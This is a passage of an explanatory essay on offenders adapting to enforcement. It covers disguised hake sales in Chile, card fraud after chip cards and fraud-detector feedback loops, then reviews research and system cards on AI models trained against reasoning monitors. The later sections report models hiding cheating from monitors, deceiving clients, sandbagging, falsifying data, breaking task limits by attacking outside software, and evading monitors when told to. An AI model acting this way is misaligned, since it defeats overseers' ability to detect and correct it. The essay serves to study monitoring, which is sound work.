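Inspections clearly reduced visible sales. The effect on all sales was smaller and not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a fall of about 30 points to a rise of about 4). By the point estimates, disguised sales replaced about a quarter of the visible sales that inspections removed (4.8 of 17.8 points), but these estimates are so imprecise that the true share could easily be much smaller or larger.

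The information campaign, by comparison, reduced visible sales and total sales by almost the same amount. Shoppers found no hidden or supposedly frozen hake in circuits that had only the campaign. That makes sense, since a vendor gains nothing by hiding fish from potential buyers.

Two details make the effect of inspections hard to estimate. Before inspections began, the circuits assigned to inspections alone had more illegal selling than the control circuits, by 11.4 points for visible sales and 9.2 for all sales. Those differences may be due to chance. But the estimates measure change from that starting point, so part of the apparent effect could be sales returning to a normal level. In the other direction, inspectors recorded visits to only 69% of the circuits they were supposed to inspect, which probably makes inspections look less effective than they are.

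The evidence that vendors changed their methods is stronger. After inspections started, 7.2% of vendors in inspected circuits sold hake they claimed was frozen, and 3.2% sold hidden hake. In control markets more than 10 kilometers from any inspected one, no vendors did either. In closer control markets, 4% of vendors did one or the other, probably because word had spread. When the shoppers returned six months later, when the ban was not in force, they found no hidden fish.

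Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak also report that by the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were disguising it. After a fourth inspection, practically all of them were. Because these are shares of the stalls still selling, they can rise without any vendor learning to disguise the fish. If 30 stalls sell openly and 3 in disguise, and 28 of the open sellers quit, the disguised share rises from 9% to 60%. Some vendors in the trial did change methods, but fewer than the 70% figure implies.

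The inspectors' records understated how common illegal sales were. Inspectors found illegal hake at 11% of the stalls they checked, about a third of the rate that the mystery shoppers observed. Disguise explains only part of the gap. Vendors could also avoid selling on days when they expected a visit, and the researchers suspect that inspectors left some visits out of their reports. Any bribes would have widened the gap too, but the shoppers couldn't safely check for them.

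The shoppers' records were also incomplete, because they showed whether a stall had hake but not how much it sold. Hidden fish probably sells more slowly, in which case inspections reduced the amount sold by more than the 13 points suggest. But the shoppers were strangers, so they would have missed a vendor who sold hake only to trusted regulars.

### Predictable and frequent inspections

The researchers also varied the timing of inspections. In 39 circuits, inspectors were meant to come at the same times every week. In the other 44, the day changed from week to week, while the number of visits stayed the same. Unpredictable inspections cut sales of any kind by 19.2 points and predictable ones by 6.0, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.036).

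Vendors seem to have worked out where and when inspectors came. In circuits that rotated between more than two markets, they shifted their illegal sales in the second half of the month toward the markets and weekdays that inspectors had skipped. This pattern is only suggestive, because the agency chose which markets to visit, partly for convenience. Moving sales to another place or day takes no particular skill, so even a vendor who could not fool an inspector could do it after noticing the inspection schedule.

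Unpredictable inspections cost about 10% more because inspectors had to be available for longer, but the estimated cost of saving one hake was $4.51, compared with $13.11 for predictable inspections.

The result on frequency is better known but much weaker. Weekly inspections cut sales by 16.2 points, and twice-weekly inspections cut them by 7.0. If frequency made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance 28% of the time (p = 0.28). VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), a public summary of the research, reports that less frequent monitoring led to greater compliance, without mentioning this uncertainty. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak make the same claim in their abstract but later acknowledge that the two effects are not statistically distinguishable.

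Their learning model could explain the result, but it allows frequent inspections to do either better or worse in the short run, so neither outcome could have been evidence against it. They registered their main comparisons before they saw any data, but not their tests of learning, and they hadn't anticipated the trick with frozen fish. Based on this trial, an agency could reasonably randomize its inspection schedule, but it would be rash to halve the number of inspections.

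### Chip cards and the fraud that followed

Criminals can copy the magnetic stripe on a payment card fairly easily and use the copy in shops, which is called counterfeit fraud. Chips are much harder to copy. British banks began introducing chip cards, and terminals that ask for a PIN, in October 2003. But chips don't stop remote purchase fraud, in which a criminal uses stolen card details to buy something online, by phone or by mail. Remote purchase fraud was therefore the obvious alternative for any blocked criminals who looked for another method.

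The first figures suggested that card fraud had moved to remote purchases. According to Pinsent Masons' *Chip and PIN sends card fraud online in the UK* (2005), losses from remote purchase fraud rose from £70.2 million in the first half of 2004 to £90.6 million a year later, while total card fraud losses fell from £252.6 million to £219.4 million. Losses from other card fraud therefore fell by £53.6 million, while remote purchase losses rose by £20.4 million. Even if displacement caused the whole rise, it offset only 38% of the fall in other card fraud losses.

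Counterfeiters also had the simpler option of keeping their method and using the copied cards abroad. American Banker's *No Easy Fixes For United Kingdom's Growing Card-Not-Present Fraud* reports that counterfeit fraud in British shops fell by more than two thirds, from £105.9 million in 2004 to £31.1 million. Yet counterfeit losses on British cards worldwide rose from £98.6 million in 2006 to £169.8 million in 2008, according to industry figures in PYMNTS's *Card fraud losses at lowest level since 2000*. The Global Treasurer's *2008 Fraud Figures Highlight Chip and PIN Impact* adds that fraud abroad nearly doubled in two years, as criminals took stolen card details to countries that had not yet adopted chips. As those countries adopted chips too, counterfeiters had fewer places to use their copies, and counterfeit fraud has nearly disappeared.

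The table combines the PYMNTS figures for 2008 and 2010 with later ones from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) by UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

| Losses on UK cards | Counterfeit | Remote purchase | All card fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | £169.8m | £328.4m | £610m |
| 2010 | £47.6m | £226.9m | £365.4m |
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | £618.1m |
| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | £671.4m |
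| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | £551.3m |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | £594.9m |

Remote purchase fraud did not rise most when counterfeit fraud fell most, as it should have if criminals had simply moved from one method to the other. Between 2008 and 2010, counterfeit losses fell by 72% and remote purchase losses also fell, by 31%. By 2010 there was hardly any counterfeit fraud left to displace, and between then and 2016 counterfeit losses fell by only £11 million while remote purchase losses rose by £205 million.

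The growth of online shopping explains much of the long-run rise. Card fraud cost 12p per £100 spent on cards in 2008 and 5.7p in 2025, which implies that card spending roughly doubled. Remote purchase fraud alone fell from about 6.5p to 4.1p per £100 of all card spending. Since online shopping's share of that spending has grown, the rate per £100 spent online must have fallen further.

Displacement probably occurred in the first years after chips arrived and offset part of the gain, but it can explain little of the rise since 2010. Some displacement could still be hidden, because better online security may have stopped many of the criminals who moved. Chips may also have led newcomers who would once have learned to copy cards to start online instead, which a comparison of yearly totals can't reveal.

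Defenders' incentives matter as well. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012* suggests that remote purchase fraud attracted little investment in security because its losses were spread over many merchants. Fraud in shops mostly cost the banks, which were few and influential and spent £1 billion to £2 billion on chips and PINs.

### Australia and the United States

Australian figures show a similar mix of fraud. According to *Fraud Statistics Jul 24 – Jun 25*, published by the payments industry body AusPayNet, counterfeit fraud made up less than 1% of the $854 million lost to card fraud in the year to June 2025, and fraud on remote purchases made up 87%.

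Fraud totals in Australia can rise with spending even when the fraud rate falls. AusPayNet's *Fraud Statistics Jan – Dec 2024* reports that remote purchase fraud within Australia rose by 11% in 2024. But domestic card spending rose by 21%, and the fraud rate fell to a record low of 97 cents per $1,000. Losses also fell by 11.1% in the year to June 2025.

Fraud at overseas online merchants has not fallen. AusPayNet's *Payments Monitor Newsletter* puts it at $10.75 per $1,000, more than ten times the domestic rate. Overseas spending is 3% of the total but accounts for 52% of card fraud. Criminals may have moved to foreign websites as Australian ones became harder to defraud, but foreign websites may also have been riskier all along.

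The United States adopted chip cards about a decade after Britain. King (2019), in *Future of US Fraud in Post EMV Environment*, looked to Britain, France and Australia for clues about what might follow. The United States did not have the surge in remote purchase fraud that many other countries had seen. Hayashi (2025), in *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States*, found only a gradual increase in the fraud rate on debit cards over the decade.

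The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City (2025), which published that research, offers two possible reasons why there was no surge. One is that American criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes, and stolen cards often worked without a PIN, so they had little reason to change methods. The other is that the payment industry had already adopted relatively advanced defenses against remote purchase fraud, the obvious alternative. Both reasons fit the idea that offenders change methods only when the next-best one is worth the trouble.

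### Smaller thefts and different scams

Since 2016 the number of remote purchase frauds on British cards has more than doubled, to 3.2 million a year, while the average loss has fallen from £300 to £132. The consumer group Which? suggests that fraudsters may be choosing smaller payments to escape banks' fraud detection. UK Finance attributes the lower average loss to extra security checks. Both explanations fit the data, so it is unclear from the figures whether fraudsters have adapted to the monitoring or the monitoring is limiting the damage.

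British banks have also seen a shift among scams in which criminals persuade account holders to send the money themselves. Losses from scams that divert a payment meant for someone else fell by about £21 million in 2025. Banks can often interrupt these scams, for instance by checking the name on the receiving account. Such checks do little when the victim trusts the recipient, as in investment and romance scams, and losses from those scams rose by about £113 million. Displacement from the first kind to the second could explain less than a fifth of that rise, even if criminals had shifted the full £21 million.

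### How a fraud detector learns from its own alerts

Banks respond to new methods by retraining their fraud detectors, but each detector affects the data used to train the next one. The current model scores each payment, and investigators have time to check only the most suspicious ones. Their findings become the labels, "fraud" or "genuine", for training the next model. Frauds that the current model scores as safe go unchecked. If the bank then assumes that unchecked payments are genuine, it trains the next model to treat similar frauds as safe.

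Suppose, with made-up numbers, that criminals commit 800 frauds of a familiar kind and 200 of a new kind in a month. The detector catches 80% of the familiar frauds and 10% of the new ones. Cardholders later report 90% of the frauds it misses.

| | Familiar frauds | New frauds | New frauds' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Caught by the detector | 640 | 20 | 3% |
| Caught or later reported | 784 | 182 | 19% |

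A model trained only on checked alerts would see 20 examples of the new fraud among 660, and would probably remain bad at spotting it. If criminals notice that the new method works and use it more, the detector falls further behind while its alerts still look accurate. Adding cardholders' reports almost completely corrects the mix of frauds in the training data. The bank can also use these reports to calculate that it caught about 11% of the new frauds, close to the true 10%.

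Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2018), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, recommend training separate models on two sets of labels marking payments as fraudulent or genuine, then combining the models' scores. Investigators' checks provide a few labels quickly, but only for payments the detection model had already flagged. Far more labels arrive later, once cardholders have had time to dispute a charge. Training separately keeps the large, older set from outweighing the small, recent one.

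Even prompt retraining only prepares a detector for methods that criminals have already used. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) proposes anticipating their next move instead. It treats detection as a game in which an opponent spends effort or money to alter a message or transaction so that it passes, much as a Chilean vendor does to hide fish. The classifier calculates which alterations would be worth making and adjusts in advance. It did better than an ordinary classifier in tests on spam email, but it requires accurate information about the opponent's options and the effort or money each would take, which a bank can only guess.

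British card issuers know how much fraud they miss mainly because customers complain. In 2025 they stopped £1.33 billion of fraud and lost £595 million, which means they stopped 69% by value, up from 61% in 2016. Buyers of illegal hake don't complain, so Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak needed mystery shoppers. A company that retrains an AI monitor on the incidents the monitor flagged has the same feedback loop as a bank, but often without complaints to reveal what the monitor missed. A user will probably notice if an agent deletes their files, but may never find out that it cheated on a test and reported success.

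Victims can also take a long time to complain. Charges on a stolen card number usually show up on the next statement, but victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realize what happened. UK Finance counts a loss when someone confirms the fraud, so some of the record scam losses of 2025 came from frauds that began years earlier, and the banks' loss figures for those earlier years were too low.

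## Does training against a monitor teach AI models to hide?

An AI model can adapt to a monitor without fear or memory, whereas a Chilean vendor who hides hake has usually seen an inspector and fears a fine. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task several times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The model doesn't remember earlier attempts, but the changes to its parameters accumulate. Bacteria similarly become resistant to a drug without knowing about it.

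Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a coding problem. Two solve it honestly and score 1, and three fail honestly and score 0. Four cheat openly, but a monitor flags them and a penalty lowers their scores from 1 to 0. One cheats in a way the monitor misses, and scores 1. A common training method compares each attempt's score with the group's average, here 0.3. The honest solutions and the unnoticed cheat each get +0.7, and the other attempts each get −0.3. Training therefore reinforces the unnoticed cheat as much as an honest solution.

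Monitoring can make a model's misbehavior harder to see by three routes:

- **Training.** Penalties for flagged behavior reinforce whatever goes unflagged, as in the example.
- **Reasoning about the monitor.** A model that has information about a monitor may take it into account during a task, even if nobody ever penalized it.
- **Selection by developers.** Developers fix the faults they can see and release the version that looks cleanest, which may be the one whose faults they can't see.

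Most of the experiments concern the first route.

### A monitor that training has blinded

A 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI set off this research. They trained a large reasoning model on coding tasks and penalized it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to pass visible programming tests while avoiding flags from a monitor that read its reasoning, and used hidden tests to identify solutions that really worked. The model cheated in 86.3% of attempts. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheats and 2.9% of the other attempts, so a flag was weak evidence that the model had not cheated.

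They then retrained the model, without using the monitor, to write reasoning that contains more information about its eventual output. Cheating fell to 26.6% of attempts, and the monitor's detection rate rose to 37.4%. In 1,000 attempts, the monitor would catch about 12 of 863 cheats before this retraining and about 100 of 266 afterward. The number of cheats caught would rise about eightfold even though cheating fell by more than two thirds, so that number alone would be misleading about how cheating changed.

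The 1.4% is not typical, because Anwar and colleagues picked a version of the model that concealed its cheating well. But an earlier experiment in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) had a similar outcome on math problems. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that earned reward from both the task and the monitor learned to write genuine-looking reasoning before a hacked answer.

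### Errors that a model can learn

Whether a model learns to evade a monitor depends partly on the kind of mistakes the monitor makes. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on coding problems with a loophole that earned full marks without a correct solution. They ran each version ten times. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run. With penalties from a probe or a language model acting as judge, it still learned to cheat in most runs.

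Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by taking the correct verdicts and flipping some at random. Those with 90% or even 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

The rewards help explain why. A cheat earned 3.5 points, and a flag subtracted 3. Against a monitor that was wrong at random 10% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 points on average, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. But a real monitor's mistakes follow a pattern. If the model finds a form of cheating that the monitor flags only one time in ten, that cheating earns 3.2 points on average, even though the monitor may still be 90% accurate on the examples its developers tested it on.

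A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how accurate it will remain once a model trains against it. Wong and colleagues tested four language models as judges. All four scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. A second monitor may also add less protection than it seems to. In three training runs against one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of the other three judges fell by 30% to 34% on the same outputs, although the model had never trained against them.

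When training penalized the model for attempts that a probe flagged, the model first drifted toward cheating that the probe already misjudged. Later its activations changed too, so that the probe gave the same text a more innocent score. This second change could also mislead other tools that read activations. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged attempts instead of penalizing them, the activations didn't shift, but the model still learned to cheat in ways the probe already missed.

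Some monitors keep working when models are trained against them. *hacktrace* (2026) compares two penalties in the extended training of Qwen3-8B, both based on monitors fitted to the same labeled examples. The cheating rate was 0.0% with one and 50.9% with the other. The comparison covers only six pairs of runs, and the better monitor lost its advantage when the researchers halved the penalty.

### Deception that fell and came back

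Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, compared fixed monitors with one that learns alongside the model. They trained three small models in three settings. In a role-play, the model acts as a professional who has secretly wronged a client and must answer the client's questions. In a search task, it can look up the answer with a tool it isn't allowed to use. In a shopping task, it has two such tools.

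With a fixed monitor, deception in the role-play fell at first and then rose sharply. The table shows another AI model's ratings of how deceptive the replies were before and after training.

| Role-play deception | Before training | Trained without a monitor | Fixed monitor | Retrained monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 88% | 93% | 87% | 6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 81% | 77% | 80% | 9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 69% | 31% | 80% | 7% |

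The two smaller models ended about as deceptive as they had started. The largest ended up far more deceptive than it did with no monitor. It admitted the hidden act in 4% of replies under the fixed monitor, compared with 87% without one, so the penalty may have discouraged confessions as well as lies.

The form of deception also changed. Under the fixed monitor, false statements became much rarer in all three models, falling from 33% to 1% of replies in Qwen3 4B. But replies that steered the client toward another explanation stayed at 98% in Gemma and rose from 86% to 95% and from 66% to 85% in the two Qwen models. Criminologists would call this displacement to another method. Counting only false statements would have missed it and made the training look highly successful.

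Fixed monitoring did better in some of the other runs. In the shopping task, it nearly eliminated use of the forbidden tools in two of the three models, although one of those two then completed only 17% of purchases properly. In the search task, two models still used the forbidden tool in almost every episode, and the third used it in 37% of episodes. With the retrained monitor, use of forbidden tools fell to about zero in both tasks.

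The search task also measures hiding directly, because the model had to state its sources. Among episodes with a forbidden lookup, Qwen3 4B didn't disclose the lookup in 7% without a monitor and 24% with the fixed monitor. That share rose from 5% to 11% for Qwen3 8B but fell from 15% to almost nothing for Gemma. The fixed monitor therefore did not consistently increase concealment.

The 80% to 87% may not be typical, for several reasons. Li and colleagues tested the fixed monitors as competitors to their own method. A second fixed monitor had very different results in the role-play, with final deception rates of 22%, 60% and 97%. Only the role-play started with ordinary models. In the search and shopping tasks, the models had already learned to rely on the forbidden tools before they were trained against the monitors.

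The retrained monitor also had help that real monitors often lack. A separate AI model checked its accusations against a full record of the interaction, which in the role-play included the secret wrongdoing. A company that retrains a monitor on its own flags has no such record.

### Low detection with no monitor to evade

A model's reasoning can fail to reveal misbehavior even if nobody has penalized the reasoning. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026), the only pressure came from a reward that contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit but rewarded answers that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two chatbot responses but rewarded a preference for the one from Google's Gemini. The third asked for correct code but rewarded code that passed some tests and failed others.

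Yan and Hewitt trained three models on each task and had another model, the monitor, read their reasoning. They calculated a monitorability score by multiplying two numbers. The first is the share of cheats the monitor flagged, adjusted for cheating that would have happened anyway. The second is an average of the shares of harmless outputs it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that never flags anything scores 0. Each cell below shows how often the model cheated after training, followed by its monitorability score.

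| Task | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Nemotron 3 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100%, 0.31 | 100%, 0.23 | 100%, 0.08 |
| Fair comparison | 100%, 0.01 | 100%, 0.04 | 93%, 0.02 |
| Correct code | 67%, 0.27 | 61%, 0.20 | 59%, 0.00 |

Models trained with the correct reward cheated at most 15% of the time on the coding task and never on the others. The monitor flagged only 18% of the cheats on average. The models mostly reasoned about their instructions, but their outputs followed the reward.

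Monitorability scores were low throughout training as cheating rose, so the models never had readable reasoning about these cheats to lose, although the paper's title says that a bad reward "degrades" monitorability. Most of these cheats, such as writing too much or favoring one brand, take no planning, so the argument that hard tasks force models to write down their reasoning doesn't apply to them. Code is a closer test of that argument, and the results varied widely between runs of the same model. The monitor did well when the model drafted its solution in its reasoning and badly when the reasoning shrank to a few words.

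These results make the other experiments harder to interpret. A low detection rate after training against a monitor may not be due to the monitor, because training on a flawed reward can produce one on its own. To measure the monitor's effect, researchers need a comparison model trained on the same reward without the monitor's penalty, such as the one Li and colleagues included.

### Documents about monitors, and the cleanest version

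Anwar and colleagues tested the second route, in which a model reasons about the monitor, by repeating an experiment by Haskins and colleagues. They first trained gpt-oss-120b on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects from customers. Further documents described a monitor that reads chains of thought and a threat to shut the model down if its reasoning revealed the concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and the training never penalized what the model wrote.

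The model then denied a defect in 55.6% of conversations about faulty products, and a monitor flagged 39.5% of those denials. After the same kind of retraining as in the programming experiment, the denial rate fell to 24.5% and the monitor flagged 93.1% of the denials. So information about a monitor seems able to change how a model reasons, even without any reward for doing so. The size of the effect is unclear because the original model denied defects too rarely to give a useful detection rate for comparison.

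The third route has the least evidence. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research warns that selecting against the cheating developers observe might only push a model toward cheating that is more likely to go undetected. It cites no experiment, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose two versions of a model each cheat 50 times in 1,000 tasks, and the monitor catches 90% of one version's cheats and 20% of the other's. The developer sees 45 cheats from the first and 10 from the second, and releases the second. Anwar and colleagues deliberately chose a version for its concealment, and a developer who picks the version with the fewest flags could do the same by accident.

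### Reasoning that OpenAI graded by accident

In May 2026, Carroll, Korbak and colleagues disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that OpenAI had exposed some models' reasoning to their graders, the language models that read a transcript and help decide its reward. OpenAI tries to keep reasoning away from graders to avoid the effect that Baker and colleagues found. It discovered the mistake when it built a system to scan past training runs for such exposure.

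According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the mistake affected 1.5% of the training attempts of GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI concluded that it was unlikely to have done much damage. Seeing the reasoning had no measurable effect on the graders' scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training of another affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no difference, but it didn't repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

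Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. It exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and the same mistake affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but he doubts that these mistakes are the main cause. Training on outputs can also affect reasoning, because models don't strongly separate the two.

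### Dose, model size or a blunt test

The OpenAI case seems to contradict the experiments in which models learned to hide. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's models were under much less pressure to do so. In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, a monitor checked every attempt for cheating, and its penalty could cancel the reward for success. OpenAI's graders had access to the reasoning in only a small share of attempts, and the reasoning barely affected the scores they gave.

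Wong and colleagues also varied the strength and frequency of the penalties. Light or infrequent penalties didn't reduce cheating at all, and the model cheated without first learning to evade the monitor. Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but carried a greater risk of evasion. In the harshest version, 40% of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. Similarly, in the model of Chile's fish vendors, sellers don't bother to hide when inspections are rare. OpenAI ran its own experiments and found no substantial change in the properties it measured, although all but one of the experiments exposed more samples to this training pressure than the accident had in any released model.

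However, a small share of a huge training run can still be a lot of training. Redwood Research guesses the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the graders' verdicts, up to 1.5 billion of those tokens would have been affected. OpenAI's comparison of graders may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change that small. Nobody has established whether hiding depends on the share of training affected or on the total amount.

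Model size explains less. Most of the models that learned to hide had 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading model is likely to have. But Baker and colleagues also found hiding in a large model, and Yan and Hewitt found no consistent difference between gpt-oss-20b and its larger sibling. Larger models might be better at evasion or might have less need to cheat, and these experiments can't separate these two possible effects.

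The concern that the test wasn't sensitive enough is harder to dismiss. Researchers who build a loophole into a small experiment can check every output for cheating, even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. OpenAI had to rely on a general monitorability score, which could stay the same even if a rare kind of revealing reasoning disappeared. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts, gets a lower reward each time and learns to stop mentioning it. That would involve only 15 of every million training attempts (the review's figure of 150 appears to be an arithmetic error), and the rest of the model's reasoning would look the same as before.

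Redwood Research puts the chance of this kind of suppression at perhaps 3% and says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident had caused. Even if suppression did occur, Redwood expects that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The bigger problem would be losing early warning that the model had such a goal.

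## Do today's AI models evade the monitors they could evade?

A model that can hide misbehavior may never do so, so ability and inclination need separate tests. To test ability, researchers instruct a model to evade a monitor and count how often it succeeds. To test inclination, they give it a chance to misbehave, without asking it to hide anything, and see what it does. The results on ability became much more worrying in late 2026, while the results on inclination are mostly reassuring but harder to trust.

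### Monitorability and control in GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed results on ability come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in September. It covers monitorability and a separate property, controllability, which is how well the model can follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning. A model can have low monitorability just because it writes very little, and high controllability without ever using it to mislead anyone.

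OpenAI measures monitorability by having Astra do a task and then asking a second model, the monitor, a question about it, such as whether a planted hint changed Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding problem. As in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, the score depends on both how many real cases the monitor flags and how many other cases it leaves alone.

OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower at most reasoning lengths when the monitor read only the reasoning. It also generally scored lower when the monitor read everything, but it scored higher when the monitor read only actions.

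Most of the drop occurred because Astra's reasoning is often short and sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared longer reasoning of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared. It remained in a test of destructive actions and in a test with health questions where the patient had expressed an opinion. In both tests, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a justification that looked independent of that information.

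The higher score for actions is only partly good news. In some tests, Astra's final answers acknowledged the planted information more often, which is an improvement. In another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid them less well. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was trying less hard to hide them.

Controllability changed more. OpenAI ran Yueh-Han and colleagues' tests and compared pieces of reasoning of similar length, because longer ones are harder to control. Among those between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a similar difference in its own version of the tests, where Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. The earlier finding that models follow such instructions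 at most 15.4% of the time is therefore out of date.

The institute also measured how well Astra does math without writing any reasoning. It estimated that Astra can solve half of the competition problems with a difficulty of about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. If the figure is even roughly right, the argument that models must write down their reasoning to do hard tasks no longer applies to many tasks it once covered. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

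OpenAI doesn't know why control increased. It is fairly confident that its grading didn't put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and quite confident that a change in the model's design isn't responsible. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened in earlier models, and it increased along with the ability to work without written reasoning. If greater general ability caused both increases, the next models will be harder to monitor even if developers make no mistakes in training.

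### When OpenAI told Astra to hide

OpenAI also instructed Astra to misbehave in simulated settings and hide it from the monitor. The results depended heavily on whether the monitor could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning.

| What Astra had to do and hide | Monitor that reads only reasoning | Monitor that also reads actions |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a decoy server | Lower detection rate than without the instruction to hide | 100% detection |
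| Sabotage copies of OpenAI's internal services | More evasion than by GPT-5.6 Sol | Almost no evasion |
| Escape a restricted environment and disable a test monitor | Some evasion, mostly when Astra reasoned briefly | No evasion |
| Answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly | Under 11% detection | Close to 0% detection |
| Do badly on programming tasks | 0% detection | 2.1% detection |

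In the first three tests, Astra had to do something conspicuous, and a monitor with access to its actions could usually detect it. The last two tests involve sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. A deliberate wrong answer looks like an honest mistake, so the actions reveal little. GPT-5.6 Sol also gave wrong answers when asked to, but the monitor that read its reasoning caught it nearly every time.

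The two low figures in the right-hand column have different causes. Both come from the first layer of the monitoring system that OpenAI uses in practice, which isn't designed specifically to find sandbagging. On the questions, this layer caught almost nothing from either model, even when OpenAI hadn't asked the model to hide. It failed to recognize the behavior and would have missed even the most naive sandbagger. On the programming tasks, the detection rate was below 50% without an instruction to hide and 2.1% with one, so hiding made a difference there.

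OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that chose to sandbag covertly. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a model that sandbagged on those tests would look less dangerous than it is.

The sabotage result is less reassuring than "almost no evasion" suggests, because it comes from a monitor designed for the test and tuned to miss as little as possible. OpenAI's real system sorts problems by priority and pages the security team only for the most urgent. Astra had some success at avoiding the top rating, so a company's monitor could flag misbehavior without paging anyone.

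OpenAI told Astra to solve math problems secretly while it worked on ordinary programming, and a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions detected this every time. The problems take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. OpenAI infers that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so evasion may be mostly limited to misbehavior that takes little thought. However, this monitor had instructions to look for irrelevant math. A monitor in real use doesn't have such specific instructions, and some of the reasoning behind a harmful plan may look innocent.

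### When nobody asked it to hide

The test with the decoy server also provides some evidence about whether models are inclined to evade monitors. OpenAI had to tell Astra to attack the server, because Astra rarely did so on its own. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack when OpenAI didn't mention monitoring. The detection rate fell substantially when OpenAI added a message about the monitor, even though the message didn't ask Astra to evade anything. OpenAI treats this as evasive behavior and didn't see it in GPT-5.6 Sol.

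This is the clearest sign of uninstructed evasion in OpenAI's results, but the setup may have encouraged it. The message also told Astra what the monitor couldn't see, which a model just ordered to attack could reasonably take as a hint. The effect also didn't appear in every test. In the one with questions about dangerous knowledge, telling Astra about the monitor made little difference to the detection rate.

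OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) emphasizes that the company's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. The overview adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. This is a fair argument about present risk, since a model that can evade monitors but is not inclined to misbehave does little harm.

Some of the evidence for the second claim depends on the monitors, though. Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol in simulated coding work, but a model whose reasoning reveals less would get fewer flags for the same conduct. OpenAI also looks for cases in which a model's thoughts about how a test is graded lead it to act in a way that makes the result misleading. On September 9 it revised the system card to stress that this measure covers only thoughts the model writes down, and to add that observing no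 failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

Tests that directly check a model's conduct avoid this problem. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a person or withheld a correction.

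However, Astra often wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. Across Apollo's tests, it did so in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehavior weak evidence of how Astra would behave outside these tests.

The UK AI Security Institute found more misbehavior when it simulated difficult cybersecurity challenges. When the instructions didn't specify whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts, sometimes deceiving their developers. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. In a subset of attempts that were especially likely to go wrong, Astra always discussed the limits of the task in its reasoning and often broke them anyway. Even while deceiving the simulated developers, it left a record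 in its reasoning that a monitor could read.

### Claude Mythos 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon

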